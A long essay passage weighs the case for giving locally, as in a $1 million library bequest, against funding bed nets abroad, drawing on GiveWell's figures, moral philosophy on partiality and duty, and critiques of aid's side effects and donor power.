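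The larger budgets also show how quickly the cost of saving a life rises. In 2015 GiveWell put it at about $3,500, and its top charities could use a little over $100 million. In its 2025 reporting year GiveWell directed $427 million and expected the money to save 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life, even if all the money is counted toward saving lives, and inflation accounts for much of the increase.

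In early 2026, however, GiveWell lowered its minimum standard for grants from 8 times the value of its cash benchmark to 6. Mosquito nets in Nigeria came out at about 15 times the benchmark and $4,300 per life, so a similar programme at the new minimum would cost about $11,000 per life, up from $8,000 at the old one. GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025 and expected to grant more than $1 billion in 2026. The cost per life at the minimum has risen, but slowly for so much extra money, and the funding gap near the advertised price now looks far larger than Hedderson supposed.

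GiveWell makes all of these estimates itself, and both it and the Against Malaria Foundation have an interest in a large funding gap. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) says that the foundation could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new money over six years. That is roughly $670 million to $830 million a year, about twice the $347 million it received in its latest financial year. Money has not always been the immediate constraint. GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025, $189 million more than it directed, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Some of this difference reflects timing, since individuals give mostly in December. But GiveWell has more than doubled its research staff since the start of 2025, which suggests that it was also short of people to investigate grants. It had already drawn criticism for holding money back, as Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay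 $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* reported.

The number of malaria deaths doesn't settle the dispute. Hoffman wrote in 2019 that deaths of the kind these charities target were falling, but Reid reports that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015. Nets could be working despite this rise. Africa's population has grown, so a similar number of deaths means a lower risk for each person, and drug resistance is spreading. Malaria spending across Africa is also under $4 billion a year. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, says in *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025* that global financing is less than half of what is needed.

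GiveWell's recent grant for nets in the Congo comes close to the experiment Hoffman wanted. The country has about 11 percent of the world's malaria deaths, or some 67,000 a year, and GiveWell expects the grant to avert about that many in total. If the nets work for four or five years, the country would have a fifth to a quarter fewer malaria deaths over that period than it would without them. A drop this large should be detectable, but the nets will go to all 26 provinces, which leaves none for comparison. Up to five provinces will get nets more often than before, and researchers could compare those with the rest. Until someone makes a comparison like this, Hoffman's complaint that GiveWell counts the money it moves more carefully than the lives it saves will remain reasonable.

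### The aid cuts of 2025

Hoffman compared the need with the wealth of foundations and said little about governments, whose aid budgets are much larger. In early 2025 the United States cancelled about 83 percent of the awards made by USAID, its main aid agency, and cut around $13 billion in assistance, according to Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*. The cut was thirty times the amount GiveWell directed that year. Spending has since resumed in part, and Congress has budgeted for a programme about as large as before, though USAID no longer exists.

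The cuts created new funding gaps that were inexpensive to fill, because they interrupted programmes that already had staff and supplies. GiveWell (2026) counts 25 grants in 2025, worth about $53 million, that directly addressed needs the cuts had created. These were 13 percent of its grantmaking, so the cuts probably don't account for most of the opportunities it found, though they may have indirectly affected other grants. The government reinstated some malaria funding, and GiveWell says its own funding guarantees kept malaria campaigns on track. Other areas lost more, and HIV prevention remains at risk.

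The gap may widen again. Malaria No More, an advocacy group, reports that the Global Fund raised less than the $18 billion it sought for its next three years. The United States gives one dollar for every two from other donors, so the fund needed $13.8 billion to receive the full American pledge, and it missed that target too. GiveWell rejected matching for Good Ventures in 2015, partly because it could leave a large donor giving too little when others held back. The Global Fund (2026) reports that GiveWell has now partnered with it to fund malaria programmes that meet GiveWell's bar, starting with $55 million.

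If a private donor fills a gap left by a government that would have restored the money anyway, the gift mostly saves taxpayers' money. Hoffman's argument leaves out this risk. A guarantee reduces it, since the guarantor pays only if the expected funds don't arrive.

### Whether small donors should spend at home instead

Kaufman replies that even if Hoffman were right that the cheapest opportunities are nearly gone, Hoffman's advice wouldn't follow, because people can do a great deal of good at higher prices. Giving $1,000 to each of the poorest billion people would cost $1 trillion, about twenty times the Gates Foundation's endowment, and each dollar would help its recipient more than it helps a typical donor. Kaufman also thinks $5,000 per life saved is much too low a ceiling. He expects that well-off donors would keep giving until saving a life cost something like $100,000, and he notes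 that the American government values a life at about $9 million.

Hoffman's post originally said that his argument "pretty much destroys" the duty to live like a monk and give the rest away, but he removed that sentence when he revised the post. Kaufman's reply shows why that claim was too strong. One participant in the forum discussion, who sympathised with Hoffman, guessed that it would cost $20,000 to $30,000 to save a life that would otherwise be lost. At the upper figure, Snowden's $1 million would still save 33 people.

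The new commitments do change what a small gift achieves. Coefficient Giving tries to keep its bar level with GiveWell's, and says it will move money between GiveWell's recommendations and its other work if the two bars diverge. A small donor who pays for nets may therefore free some of Good Ventures' money for another grant near the bar. By the rough conversion above, a donor should expect to pay about $11,000 per life saved rather than $4,300, and Snowden's money would save about 90 people instead of 230. Charities that quote average results to donors ought to mention this large discount.

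But the discount is far too small to make home the better place to save lives. Hoffman doesn't estimate how much money helps a donor's friends and neighbours, and the American cash trials found little lasting benefit from much larger sums. His advice to try specific things nearby is better supported by the fact that donors can check the results. Snowden could have seen whether people at the Whitehall branch borrowed the books, but if she had paid for nets, neither she nor the families who slept under them could have known which children would otherwise have died.

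## Goods and duties that an impartial ranking leaves out

A donor can accept GiveWell's figures, believe that the funding gap is real, and still think that Snowden was right to leave her money to the library. One defence is that her gift did some good that a count of deaths and incomes leaves out. Another is that she owed the library something she did not owe to families in Nigeria. An effective altruist can try to add the missing good to the count, but a debt is harder to add because it gives Snowden a reason to act that other donors don't share.

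### Ties to particular people

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality in the 1970s. He discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams wrote that if the man first asks himself whether morality permits him to prefer her, he has "one thought too many", because the fact that she is his wife should be reason enough. Williams also thought it absurd to ask people to drop the projects that give their lives meaning whenever doing so would produce more good overall. He argued that this demand would undermine their integrity, by which he meant the connection between what people do and what they care about most deeply.

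Applied to giving, the argument goes like this:

1. Some relationships and commitments give people reasons that do not depend on how much good results.
2. These reasons are sometimes strong enough to justify doing less good overall.
3. A tie to a town or a library can be a commitment of this kind.
4. A donor may therefore sometimes give to the town or the library, even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

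In a passage quoted in Savannah Pearlman's *Solidarity Over Charity* (2023), even Singer allows that parents have a special responsibility for their own children. He defends this partiality on the impartial grounds that children thrive in close families and nobody can love a child without caring more about that child than about others. Williams would have thought this missed the point, since the general benefits of the practice are not why parents feed their children. But Singer's reason gives some idea of where partiality should stop, since it is much less clear that the world needs donors who favour their own library.

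The premise about towns and libraries is the weak one. After thirty years at the Whitehall branch, Snowden may well have debts of gratitude and loyalty. But living near a library isn't much of a relationship with it, so someone who moved to Columbus last month has few such debts.

By the income rule, cash does about twenty times as much good in Kenya as in Texas and Illinois. To favour giving it locally, a donor in those states would have to count a benefit to a neighbour more than about twenty times as heavily as the same benefit to a stranger. If the donor counted it ten times as heavily, Kenya would still come out ahead by two to one. Many people would give their own child more than twentyfold weight, but they probably would not give that much to someone who happens to live in the same town.

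A duty can, however, take priority over doing more good instead of being weighed against it. A donor who has borrowed $500 from a neighbour should normally repay it before buying bed nets, even though the nets would do more good. Once she has repaid it, that duty no longer limits how she uses the rest of her money. Chappell's conciliatory version of effective altruism allows limited duties like this one. The philanthrolocalist case requires duties to a place that last as long as the donor has money to give. Those are harder to justify, unless they are a way of dividing up the work of looking after everyone.

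### Vance, Francis and the order of love

In early 2025 this became a public dispute between the American vice president, JD Vance, and the Pope. According to the National Catholic Reporter's *JD Vance is wrong*, Vance told Fox News on 29 January that Christians love their family first, then their neighbour, their community and their fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. He was discussing immigration, and Word on Fire's *First, Love Locally* (2025) quotes him as saying that an American's compassion "belongs first to your fellow citizens".

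Rory Stewart, a British politician, called this reading of Christianity bizarre. A 2025 Vox column, *JD Vance accidentally directed us to a crucial moral question*, points out that Stewart had been president of GiveDirectly. Vance told Stewart to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for the order of love, and asked whether he really thought he had the same duties to a stranger thousands of miles away as to his own children. First Things' *JD Vance States the Obvious About Ordo Amoris* recounts the exchange.

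Twelve days after the interview, Pope Francis wrote to the American bishops about mass deportations. *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops* (Francis, 2025) did not name Vance, but the Catholic magazine *America* took one paragraph as an apparent reply to him. Francis wrote that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He told Christians to find the true order of love in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a wounded stranger. He also accepted that a nation may defend itself and regulate migration.

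Both men could find support in the tradition. Augustine held that people should love everyone equally but, since they cannot help everyone, should first help those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close to them. Thomas Aquinas also generally put closer relations first, but thought that a stranger in extreme need could come before one's father if the father's need was less urgent. Stephen Pope (2026), in *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, criticises Vance and argues that any Christian ordering of love must give high priority to the very poor, at home and abroad. Families at risk of malaria have much greater needs than library readers, so the older doctrine gives a donor to a suburban library less support than Vance's summary suggests.

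Vance's question about children is fair, and nearly everyone would answer it as he expected. But that answer doesn't show that fellow citizens come before foreigners, since most Americans are strangers to one another. Putting citizens first would take a separate argument, perhaps one based on the laws and taxes they share. That argument would apply more strongly to a government, which spends its citizens' money on their behalf, than to a donor spending her own.

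An order of priority also doesn't settle how much to give at each level. In *Money Saved By Canceling Programs Does Not Immediately Flow*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests a rule of thumb of setting aside 1 percent of the government's budget for foreigners and spending it as effectively as possible. He doubts that the underlying problem has a good solution, but a fixed share at least keeps distant needs from overwhelming everything else without treating them as worthless.

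### Care and solidarity as goods in themselves

Pearlman thinks that counting deaths averted and incomes raised leaves out relationship goods, her term for community-building, solidarity and the care people organise for one another. She imagines walking to a coffee shop in the snow and meeting John, a homeless man with nowhere warm to go until the shelter reopens in the evening. She can spend $8 on a hot drink and a sandwich for him, or send the money abroad to deworm eight children.

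Pearlman would buy the sandwich. Doing so treats John with respect and starts a bond between two people from the same town, and she thinks these things are valuable in themselves. She is arguing against effective altruists who consider it a duty to do the most good. In a 2017 survey she cites, 57 percent of the effective altruists who responded called effective altruism a moral duty. She thinks people have a broad duty to relieve suffering, which they can meet either by buying the sandwich or by deworming the children.

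Her most persuasive example comes from her own mutual aid group. A woman who had not had her hair done since her teenage daughter died of cancer asked whether anyone would come to her house to cut and colour it, and several members offered. What they gave her was worth far more than the price of a haircut. Because members lived nearby, they also learned things that a distant funder would probably have missed. For example, they raised money for new heaters after police raids on homeless camps left people without them.

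These examples show that care has value in itself, but not that it is worth more than what the money could do elsewhere. Pearlman calls the gains in dignity, respect and care priceless. Taken literally, that would mean no number of dewormed children could outweigh giving one person a sandwich, which is hard to believe.

When a child in Nigeria dies of malaria, the death ends the child's relationships with parents, siblings and neighbours. Counting relationship goods properly would therefore raise the value of bed nets as well, perhaps by more than it raised the value of a library. A donor who pays for nets, however, doesn't take part in the relationships they protect. The chance to take part is a good reason to join a mutual aid group, but it is partly a benefit to the donor.

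The size of the gift matters too. Spending $8 on nets in Nigeria buys about a 1 in 540 chance of saving a life, and few people would blame Pearlman for choosing John instead. But $1 million spent on nets would save about 230 lives. Mutual aid groups seldom face a choice on that scale because they have so little money. Pearlman's group stopped taking requests for rent because it could not meet them.

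Ricky Mouser (2023), in *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that an impartial donor should support some mutual aid alongside the usual charities, though he does not claim that it beats every alternative. He worries that effective altruists are on a "firefighter's treadmill", rescuing whoever costs least to rescue next without changing the institutions that keep putting people in danger. Members of a mutual aid group meet as equals, learn how their problems are connected, and may organise to address the causes. Mouser thinks supporting mutual aid is consistent with impartiality, because people can give special attention to their own cousins without believing that other people's cousins matter less.

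Mouser argues from results, so an effective altruist can accept his case more easily than Pearlman's, but it also needs evidence of results. He gives examples, such as the shared rides during the Montgomery bus boycott, but doesn't estimate how often mutual aid leads to political change. Pearlman is more pessimistic. She writes that solidarity and care often fail to change institutions, so she relies on their value in themselves. If she is right that they often fail, Mouser has given impartial donors only a weak reason to join in.

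### Learning to care by working with neighbours

Schambra thinks that local associations teach generosity as well as self-government. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, he writes that Americans tend toward materialism and individualism, and that they become public-spirited by working with neighbours on something that affects them directly, not through grand causes. He adds that the movements for abolition, women's suffrage and civil rights began in local associations and depended on them. If effective altruists persuade donors to neglect such groups, they may weaken the generosity that their own appeals depend on.

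If Schambra is right that local associations produce future donors, an impartial donor has a reason to support them. But he offers little evidence that they do. He cites a 2010 survey in which only 16 percent of American donors gave according to calculations of impact. The survey shows how Americans choose charities, not whether giving locally makes them more generous. Global giving also seems unlikely to weaken local associations while international affairs receives about 5 percent of American giving. One more donor who buys bed nets will hardly reduce the funding of the nation's clubs and churches, though it would be different if most donors did the same.

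Schambra's argument also supports giving time more strongly than giving money. People learn to settle differences by meeting, and a donor who posts a cheque to a library meets no more people than one who posts it to the Against Malaria Foundation. Snowden probably did more for civic life during her thirty years behind the desk than through her bequest. Associations do need money for rent and heating, but a donor who accepts the whole argument could still follow Giving What We Can's suggestion to volunteer nearby and send money abroad.

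### Effective at what?

Some local donors object to the word "effective" itself. They say a gift is always effective at something, and the donor's values determine what that is. Someone who wants more people in Whitehall to read can compare longer library hours with new books and pay for whichever works better. She has then thought carefully about her giving, even if she never considered giving to fight malaria.

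Amy Berg (2018), in *Effective Altruism*, asks whether the movement could count such a donor as a member. She calls a gift overall-effective if it promotes the impartial good and value-effective if it promotes whatever the donor happens to value. She then describes a series of donors who care about reproductive health:

- Anne pays for care for very poor women in developing countries.
- Beatriz supports access to care in the United States.
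- Chuck lives in a wealthy town where care is already good, and gives to the group his sister works for, which tries to make it better.
- Dahlia wants people to suffer and pays to keep them from getting care.
- Evelyn hears an upsetting news story and writes a cheque to whichever organisation has just sent her a flyer.

A movement that welcomed value-effective giving could criticise Dahlia for her cruelty and Evelyn for her carelessness, but it would have no grounds to criticise Chuck, who chose his goal for the same kind of personal reasons as Anne and pursues it just as well. Berg concludes that effective altruists have to keep their impartial standard, because without it they could offer only the common-sense advice to pick the better of two charities with exactly the same aim. She leaves open whether that standard is correct.

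In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Chong-Ming Lim starts from the movement's claim to be open to many moral views. Effective altruists often point out that training one guide dog costs $40,000 to $50,000, while preventing a case of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, costs $20 to $100. Lim replies that a donor who prefers the guide dog may simply have different values. If the movement is as open as it claims, its members can't treat this as a mistake. Taken together, Berg's and Lim's arguments imply that effective altruists must either insist on the impartial good and turn away people with other moral views, or welcome those people and give up much of their criticism.

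Berg's answer seems the more candid one, and a local donor who accepts it gives up only the name "effective altruist". But choosing means carefully doesn't show that the goal is worth choosing. Even if Chuck spent his money as effectively as possible, he would still have to explain why he spent it in a rich town, and for that he would need one of the other arguments, such as a duty to his sister or the value of what his neighbours do together.

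### When giving is optional but the choice of charity is not

Theron Pummer (2016) argues in *Whether and Where to Give* that a donor may be free to keep her money without being free to give it to any decent charity she likes, though many people assume otherwise. He imagines two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. A bystander can stop either train, but not both, by sacrificing an arm. She may refuse, because an arm is a lot to lose. But Pummer thinks that if she does give up her arm, it would be wrong to save the one instead of the hundred. In his view, it is wrong to do something much worse than an available alternative if the better act requires no greater sacrifice and other things are equal.

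The philosopher Jeff McMahan finds it odd to say that a bystander who saves one person does wrong while a bystander who saves nobody does not. Pummer replies that saving one would be fine if that were the only possible rescue, but that someone who saves only one does wrong by refusing to save many more people at no extra sacrifice.

A donor who is told that her local gift is wrong may also keep the money instead of giving it elsewhere. Williams feared that Singer's argument would have this sort of effect, a "defensive and resentful contraction of concern". Pummer answers that bad effects would not make his view false, and that a few donors who switched to much better charities could make up for many who quit. If the better charity did 100 times as much good, one donor who switched would make up for 99 who stopped giving.

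Suppose a donor in Columbus has $1,000 that she has no duty to give away. She could give it to the library or spend it on nets, which would have roughly a 23 percent chance of saving someone, at $4,300 per life saved. If she cares equally about the two causes and owes the library nothing, Pummer's principle permits her to keep the money or buy nets, but not to give it to the library.

Most donors to libraries do care more about the library, which makes buying nets a greater sacrifice for them. Pummer counts attachments, projects and relationships when measuring sacrifice, so his basic principle no longer applies. He therefore extends it to cases where doing more good requires a slightly greater sacrifice. If the bystander would lose her arm by saving the one, and would lose her arm and get a mild sore throat by saving the hundred, it would still be wrong to save the one, because the extra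 sacrifice is too small to be much of an excuse.

In *Being right on the money*, Hilary Greaves describes a neighbour's child coming to her door to collect sponsorship for Save the Children. Greaves's £5 would do more good at a top-ranked charity, but refusing would seem churlish. She argues that if a person's own interests and relationships justify keeping some money, they can also justify giving some of it to a less effective cause, provided the donor has a good personal reason. Pummer partly agrees. But Greaves would not excuse random giving. Someone who gives to cancer research because a relative died of cancer should still look for the cancer charity that does the most for patients.

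Her point suggests a test for the $1,000. Suppose that, leaving aside the good the library does, the donor would mind seeing the money go to nets instead about as much as losing $50. If that excuses her from taking a 23 percent chance of saving a life, then by the same standard she could let a child die rather than pay about $215, which very few people would accept. If saving a life costs $11,000, roughly the figure for a programme at GiveWell's current minimum, the amount rises to $550, which is hardly better. But if giving up the library gift would hurt her as much as losing the whole $1,000, she has as good an excuse for giving to the library as for keeping the money. Pummer leaves open how much sacrifice between these extremes is too much to ask.

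To defend the library gift, someone has to deny at least one of these claims:

- **Nets do much more good.** Relationship goods might narrow the gap, but they would have to be very large. Rankings can also be too crude to compare some charities. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe two farmers who can move a boulder together though neither can move it alone. A funder who looked only at the first farmer's results would never pay for the second. This helps a campaign for political change more than it helps a library, and Côté and Steuwer accept that the usual method suits bed nets.
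- **Choosing nets costs the donor little more.** She can deny this if the library has been a large part of her life, but not if she just slightly prefers it.
- **Other things are equal.** A promise or a debt of gratitude to the library would make them unequal, at least until she has honoured it.
- **It is wrong to do much less good at little extra cost.** She might say that it's her money and she can do as she likes with it. Pummer replies that owning $1,000 would not make it acceptable to save one stranger with it when the same sum would save a hundred.

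The donor can also divide the money. Pummer thinks her attachments may permit her to give part of it to the library, but that the rest should not go to a much less effective cause.

Snowden's case differs in that she left the money in her will. She could not have spent it on herself after her death, so the usual reason for letting people keep their money does little to excuse her choice. Her best defence is her thirty years at the branch, a far stronger personal reason for giving than a child collecting sponsorship at the door. It justifies a generous gift to the library, though perhaps not the whole $1 million. Half would still have been a remarkable bequest to the library and the schools, and the other half could have saved about 115 lives at $4,300 each, or 45 at $11,000.

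## What giving from abroad does to the places that receive it

Nets bought with Snowden's money would have gone to places with their own clinics and governments, where people vote, use public services, and may disagree with a donor or one another about what should come first. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Gabriel imagines a donor choosing between a programme that lifts literate men in towns out of poverty and one that works with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who need help more but gain less per dollar. A donor who counts only total welfare will choose the men whenever such a choice comes up, so the widows and disabled people may never get help.

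Other critics make a stronger claim, that aid can leave some people worse off than if the donor had stayed away.

### When better-off users leave public services

Clough (2015), in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, warns that charities can damage the public services they work beside. Emily Clough is a political scientist who studies this problem in India. Her argument runs as follows:

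1. A charity opens a good school or clinic near a bad public one.
2. The families who switch first tend to be the better-off and better-informed among the poor.
3. Those families were also the likeliest to complain when a teacher or nurse failed to turn up.
4. Once they leave, officials feel less pressure and the public service gets worse.
5. The poorest families still depend on it.

Randomised trials can miss this damage and may even make it look like a benefit. Suppose twenty villages share a government clinic, and a charity starts work in ten of them, chosen at random. If the clinic then declines, health suffers most in the ten villages without the charity. A researcher comparing the two groups will see a large benefit, but part of the difference will come from the comparison villages getting worse.

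The argument fits schools better than bed nets. Parents choose between schools, whereas a net campaign offers nets to every household without requiring anyone to give up a public service. But government clinics also hand out nets to pregnant women and to mothers who bring babies for vaccination, and big campaigns could weaken this routine distribution. GiveWell raised this worry about its own grants in 2023. In December 2025, it reported in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* that it had not yet considered any grant specifically for routine net distribution.

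It has gone further with vitamin A supplements, and in September 2025 it recommended a grant to help Côte d'Ivoire and two Nigerian states move from campaigns to routine delivery. An earlier vitamin A grant in Nigeria did less good than expected, partly because routine coverage had risen in the meantime. In that case, at least, the public service grew while the charity was working there, though it might have grown faster without the charity.

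### Health workers who change employers

The philosopher Larry Temkin had long urged people to support aid, but in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022) he worries about its effects. He fears that charities hire away capable people whom a poor country's government needs, and that rulers have less reason to answer to their citizens when foreigners provide services.

Direct evidence supports the first of these fears. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) found that when a large foreign charity began offering basic health care in rural villages, the results depended on whom it hired.

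| Village before the charity came | Whom the charity hired | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had a government health worker | That worker | Health care and infant mortality got worse |
| Had a government health worker | Someone else | Health improved |
| Had no government health worker | A new health worker | Health improved, but more village schools closed and attendance fell |

The charity hired away the government's worker in half of the villages that had one. *The Charity Trap*, an essay on the study, puts the share at 39 percent and adds that people in those villages became about 23 percent less likely to receive care from any health worker. The school closures have a similar explanation, since schools and clinics recruit from the same few educated people.

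The charity chose whom to hire, so the villages where it took the government's worker may have differed in other ways from those where it did not. The main difference seems to be how scarce skilled people were. The version published in 2025, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity*, reports that the charity often hired the government worker where skilled people were scarce, but hired a second person where they were more plentiful, adding to what the government provided.

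This is one charity in one country, but it shows that a well-meant health programme can do more harm than good in a particular village. The danger is greatest for charities that employ permanent health staff. A net campaign needs many workers for a short time every few years, so it may take nurses away from a clinic temporarily but need not cause the clinic to lose its only nurse.

### Governments that leave the work to donors

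The second fear is harder to test. *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman, 2020) describes how free health care from abroad might relieve a government of pressure to pay for its own. The government would then have less need to build a tax system, demand sacrifices from the rich or run its ministries well, and citizens would have less reason to hold it to account. Cash transfers may similarly reduce the pressure for a welfare state.

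Theodore Lechterman, a political theorist, points out that local governments in Japan's Yamanashi Prefecture eradicated a parasitic disease through long campaigns, and that Paraguay eliminated malaria through public policy. These cases show that competent governments can eliminate diseases, but not that charity stops other governments from becoming competent. To test that, researchers would have to compare places that received aid with similar places that did not, and follow both for years. The American aid cuts of 2025 may give them a chance to see whether governments step in when foreign money stops.

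GiveWell could have investigated sooner how much its bed net charity displaced government health spending. As Lechterman notes, it wrote in 2016 that it had "little sense" of this. In May 2024 it paid $197,000 for a study that would ask health ministries and other funders why they weren't already paying for its programmes (GiveWell, *Center for Global Development*, 2024). It also planned to look back at campaigns it had nearly funded to see whether anyone else paid for them. By December 2025 most of this work had not begun, and GiveWell scored its own progress at 5 out of 10. It had understandably put the work off because the aid cuts were changing what other funders did.

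Temkin also sees a possible conflict between what is best for each donor to do and what is best for all of them together. One gift of $5,000 may save a child and will hardly change how a government behaves, but thousands of such gifts might let the government neglect its clinics. If so, a donor can't judge the total effect of aid by adding up estimates for single gifts, because those estimates leave out this harm. Nobody can say how large the harm is without evidence that governments do respond in this way.

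### Side effects missing from the estimates

Wenar (2024), in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, compares aid to a drug. Doctors prescribe drugs with known side effects, and Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, thinks giving to aid can be admirable too. He objects to advertising the benefits without the harms, especially since the benefits may go to some poor people and the harms to others. He gives several examples:

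- People use some bed nets for fishing. The fine mesh may deplete fish that other families eat.
- New Incentives, a GiveWell top charity, pays mothers in northern Nigeria to have their children vaccinated. A bandit looking for its money killed two people and kidnapped two children.
- Angry parents in Tanzania rioted after a mass deworming programme gave their children pills without asking them.
- Aid can increase attacks by armed insurgents.

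To show how receiving aid from abroad might feel, Wenar imagines a future in which America has become poor and Chinese trillionaires send life-extending pills to its schools. A father learns of the scheme when his children fall ill in class. The children soon recover and may live longer, but he has good reason to be angry that nobody asked him.

GiveWell's reply appears in *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. GiveWell says that its recommendations already take side effects into account, that most of Wenar's facts come from its own website, and that parts of his article are misleading. One participant adds that many of the effects GiveWell leaves out are good and that most are fairly small.

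GiveWell considers drawbacks, but its estimate for nets in Nigeria combines them with extra benefits in a single upward adjustment of 53 percent. A donor who sees only the cost per life saved cannot tell what harms GiveWell considered or who suffers them. Counting the two killings would probably make little difference to the estimate for New Incentives. According to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the programme averted about twice as many deaths as expected, mainly because it cost half as much. But the people killed are not the children who benefited, and the victims' families might reasonably want the charity to acknowledge the deaths and make its cash harder to steal. Gabriel's proposed "rights audit", which would check each recommended programme for serious harm to particular people, would meet much of Wenar's complaint at little cost.

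Chappell objects that Wenar's article will discourage donations and so cause deaths, even though Wenar says he isn't claiming that aid doesn't work. He compares Wenar to a writer who disavows xenophobia but publishes only alarming stories about crimes by immigrants. The comparison fits the article's emphasis, since Wenar spends far more words on harms than on the children who survive. But it gives GiveWell no reason to keep the harms off its front page, because GiveWell could print them beside the benefits and let donors compare the two.

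### Donors nobody elected

Lechterman would object even to aid with no side effects. He draws on a common view among political philosophers that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. He argues that people who depend on a foreign charity for health care are likewise under the power of donors, who can withdraw it whenever their rankings change. Donors who fund only what they consider cost-effective also treat their own judgment as better than local people's.

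Withdrawing foreign funding can harm the places that received it. GiveWell now accounts for what happens when New Incentives stops paying mothers, which lowers its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness by 10 to 30 percent in new states. It has done less to study the effect of ending its other programmes.

Lechterman also argues that many poor people would accept a shorter life in exchange for freedom from domination. He cites a survey of 60,000 people in 50 countries, in which the poor tended to complain less of physical pain than of powerlessness, shame and humiliation. But people can resent humiliation without being willing to accept a child's death to avoid it. In an IDinsight survey, people in Ghana and Kenya put a higher value on preventing deaths than GiveWell's staff had. The people in the 50-country survey also resented the arbitrary commands of local authorities, which suggests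 that giving those authorities more control over aid would not always free the poor from domination.

Lechterman's main alternative is political reform, since a small chance of fixing a bad institution may be worth more than many certain but modest benefits. Singer cites Oxfam's campaign to have Ghana spend oil revenue on small farmers, which he estimates returned 580 percent in a year. Lechterman replies that Oxfam succeeded because it had spent decades building expertise and local partnerships, which donors would not have funded if they had demanded a measurable return on every campaign. Paying for reform can also give donors unequal influence. Rich foundations have spent heavily to reshape American public schools, and Lechterman objects to this for the same reason he objects to donors' influence in aid. A foreigner who pays for a campaign in Ghana may have more influence there than one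 who pays for bed nets.

### How GiveWell checks with people nearby

GiveWell has responded mostly by collecting better information. In a podcast recorded in December 2025, GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen described a trip to Uganda where he heard of workers throwing mosquito nets into a crowd. He had believed that village health workers could test for and treat malaria, but the ones he met had neither tests nor medicine and could only send patients to a government clinic.

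Such checks can change cost-effectiveness estimates a great deal. One independent survey found that far fewer households were chlorinating their water than the charity had reported. According to GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026), this cut the estimate for a $65 million programme from about 7 times the benchmark to about 2. GiveWell has since hired two research organisations to run surveys, and expects to spend $6 million to $20 million on them over three years. Based on survey data and talks with malaria specialists, it also now thinks that 25 to 30 percent of young children would sleep under a net without a campaign, rather than 5 to 10 percent, which lowers its estimate of the nets' cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25 percent.

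GiveWell expected this local work to take about 5 percent of its researchers' time in 2026, or roughly three full-time jobs, and less than 1 percent of its grant money. It hadn't yet asked people in Nigeria, which receives a large share of its funding, how they weigh income against survival. Its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, explained that GiveWell doesn't let country offices make grants because it wants to compare every programme in the same terms, even though a local office would know more about its own country. This is a sensible way to find the best use of money, but it does little to answer Lechterman. Most of these surveys ask whether people received a net or chlorinated their water, and an office in a rich country still makes the decision.

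Some grants give governments a larger role. In April 2025 GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid for small teams of advisers in the health ministries of five African countries, according to GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) Technical Support Units (TSUs) (April 2025)* (2025). The budget was about $4.7 million, and each ministry was to confirm in writing that the work matched its priorities. The forum post *Technical Support Units* objects that rich countries have spent billions on such advice since the 1950s with little evidence that it works. Supporting a specific service may be safer. GiveWell reports that the charity Evidence Action helped government clinics in Liberia test pregnant women for syphilis. By the charity's own figures, the share tested rose from 11 to 88 percent in about four years. Charity and government figures have disagreed in some similar programmes, so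 the exact rise is uncertain.

### Priorities set in poorer countries

Effective altruists in poorer and middle-income countries, and some in rich ones such as Singapore, have also begun to set their own priorities. Their work combines two aims that can lead to different choices. One is to do the most good in the world with the money, skills and contacts available in a particular country. The Singapore group roughly followed this approach in choosing AI safety and alternatives to meat as work its country was well placed to do. The other aim is to do the most good within one country. Doebem, a Brazilian organisation, looks for the best health and development charities in Brazil. A list from the Philippines covers both aims, with eleven areas ranging from reducing poverty there to building the effective altruism movement.

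In Burkina Faso, helping locally and doing the most good often mean funding the same work, because preventing malaria there is among the best uses of money anywhere. In Colombia, the two aims conflict. A preliminary comparison suggests that health programmes there do about a tenth as much good per dollar as in Nigeria, so an impartial Colombian donor would send money to Nigeria. But suppose a group in Bogotá could persuade its neighbours to give either $20,000 to Nigeria or $300,000 to good Colombian charities. The $300,000 would do as much good as about $30,000 in Nigeria, so even an impartial group should recommend the Colombian charities.

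Local groups also know the local language and politics, and have to live with the results of their advice. Like GiveWell, they are unelected, but their neighbours can at least argue with them in person.

### Whether to stay home or hand over control

These objections favour giving in a rich country only if the harms of aid cancel most of its benefit. GiveWell's current minimum for a programme is 6 times its benchmark, an old estimate of the good that cash does in poor countries. In November 2024 GiveWell raised its estimate for GiveDirectly's cash transfers to 3 to 4 times that benchmark, so a programme at the minimum does only about 1.5 to 2 times as much good as cash. By the income rule, cash does about 20 times as much good in Kenya as in the United States. Together, these figures suggest that a programme at the minimum does roughly 30 to 40 times as much good as handing out cash in Ohio.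 Even if a well-chosen Ohio charity did ten times as much good as cash there, side effects would have to wipe out at least two thirds of the foreign programme's benefit for the two to be equal. That did happen in the Ugandan villages that lost their health worker, but health improved in the other Ugandan villages. Columbus would be the better choice on these grounds only if losses that large were the usual result.

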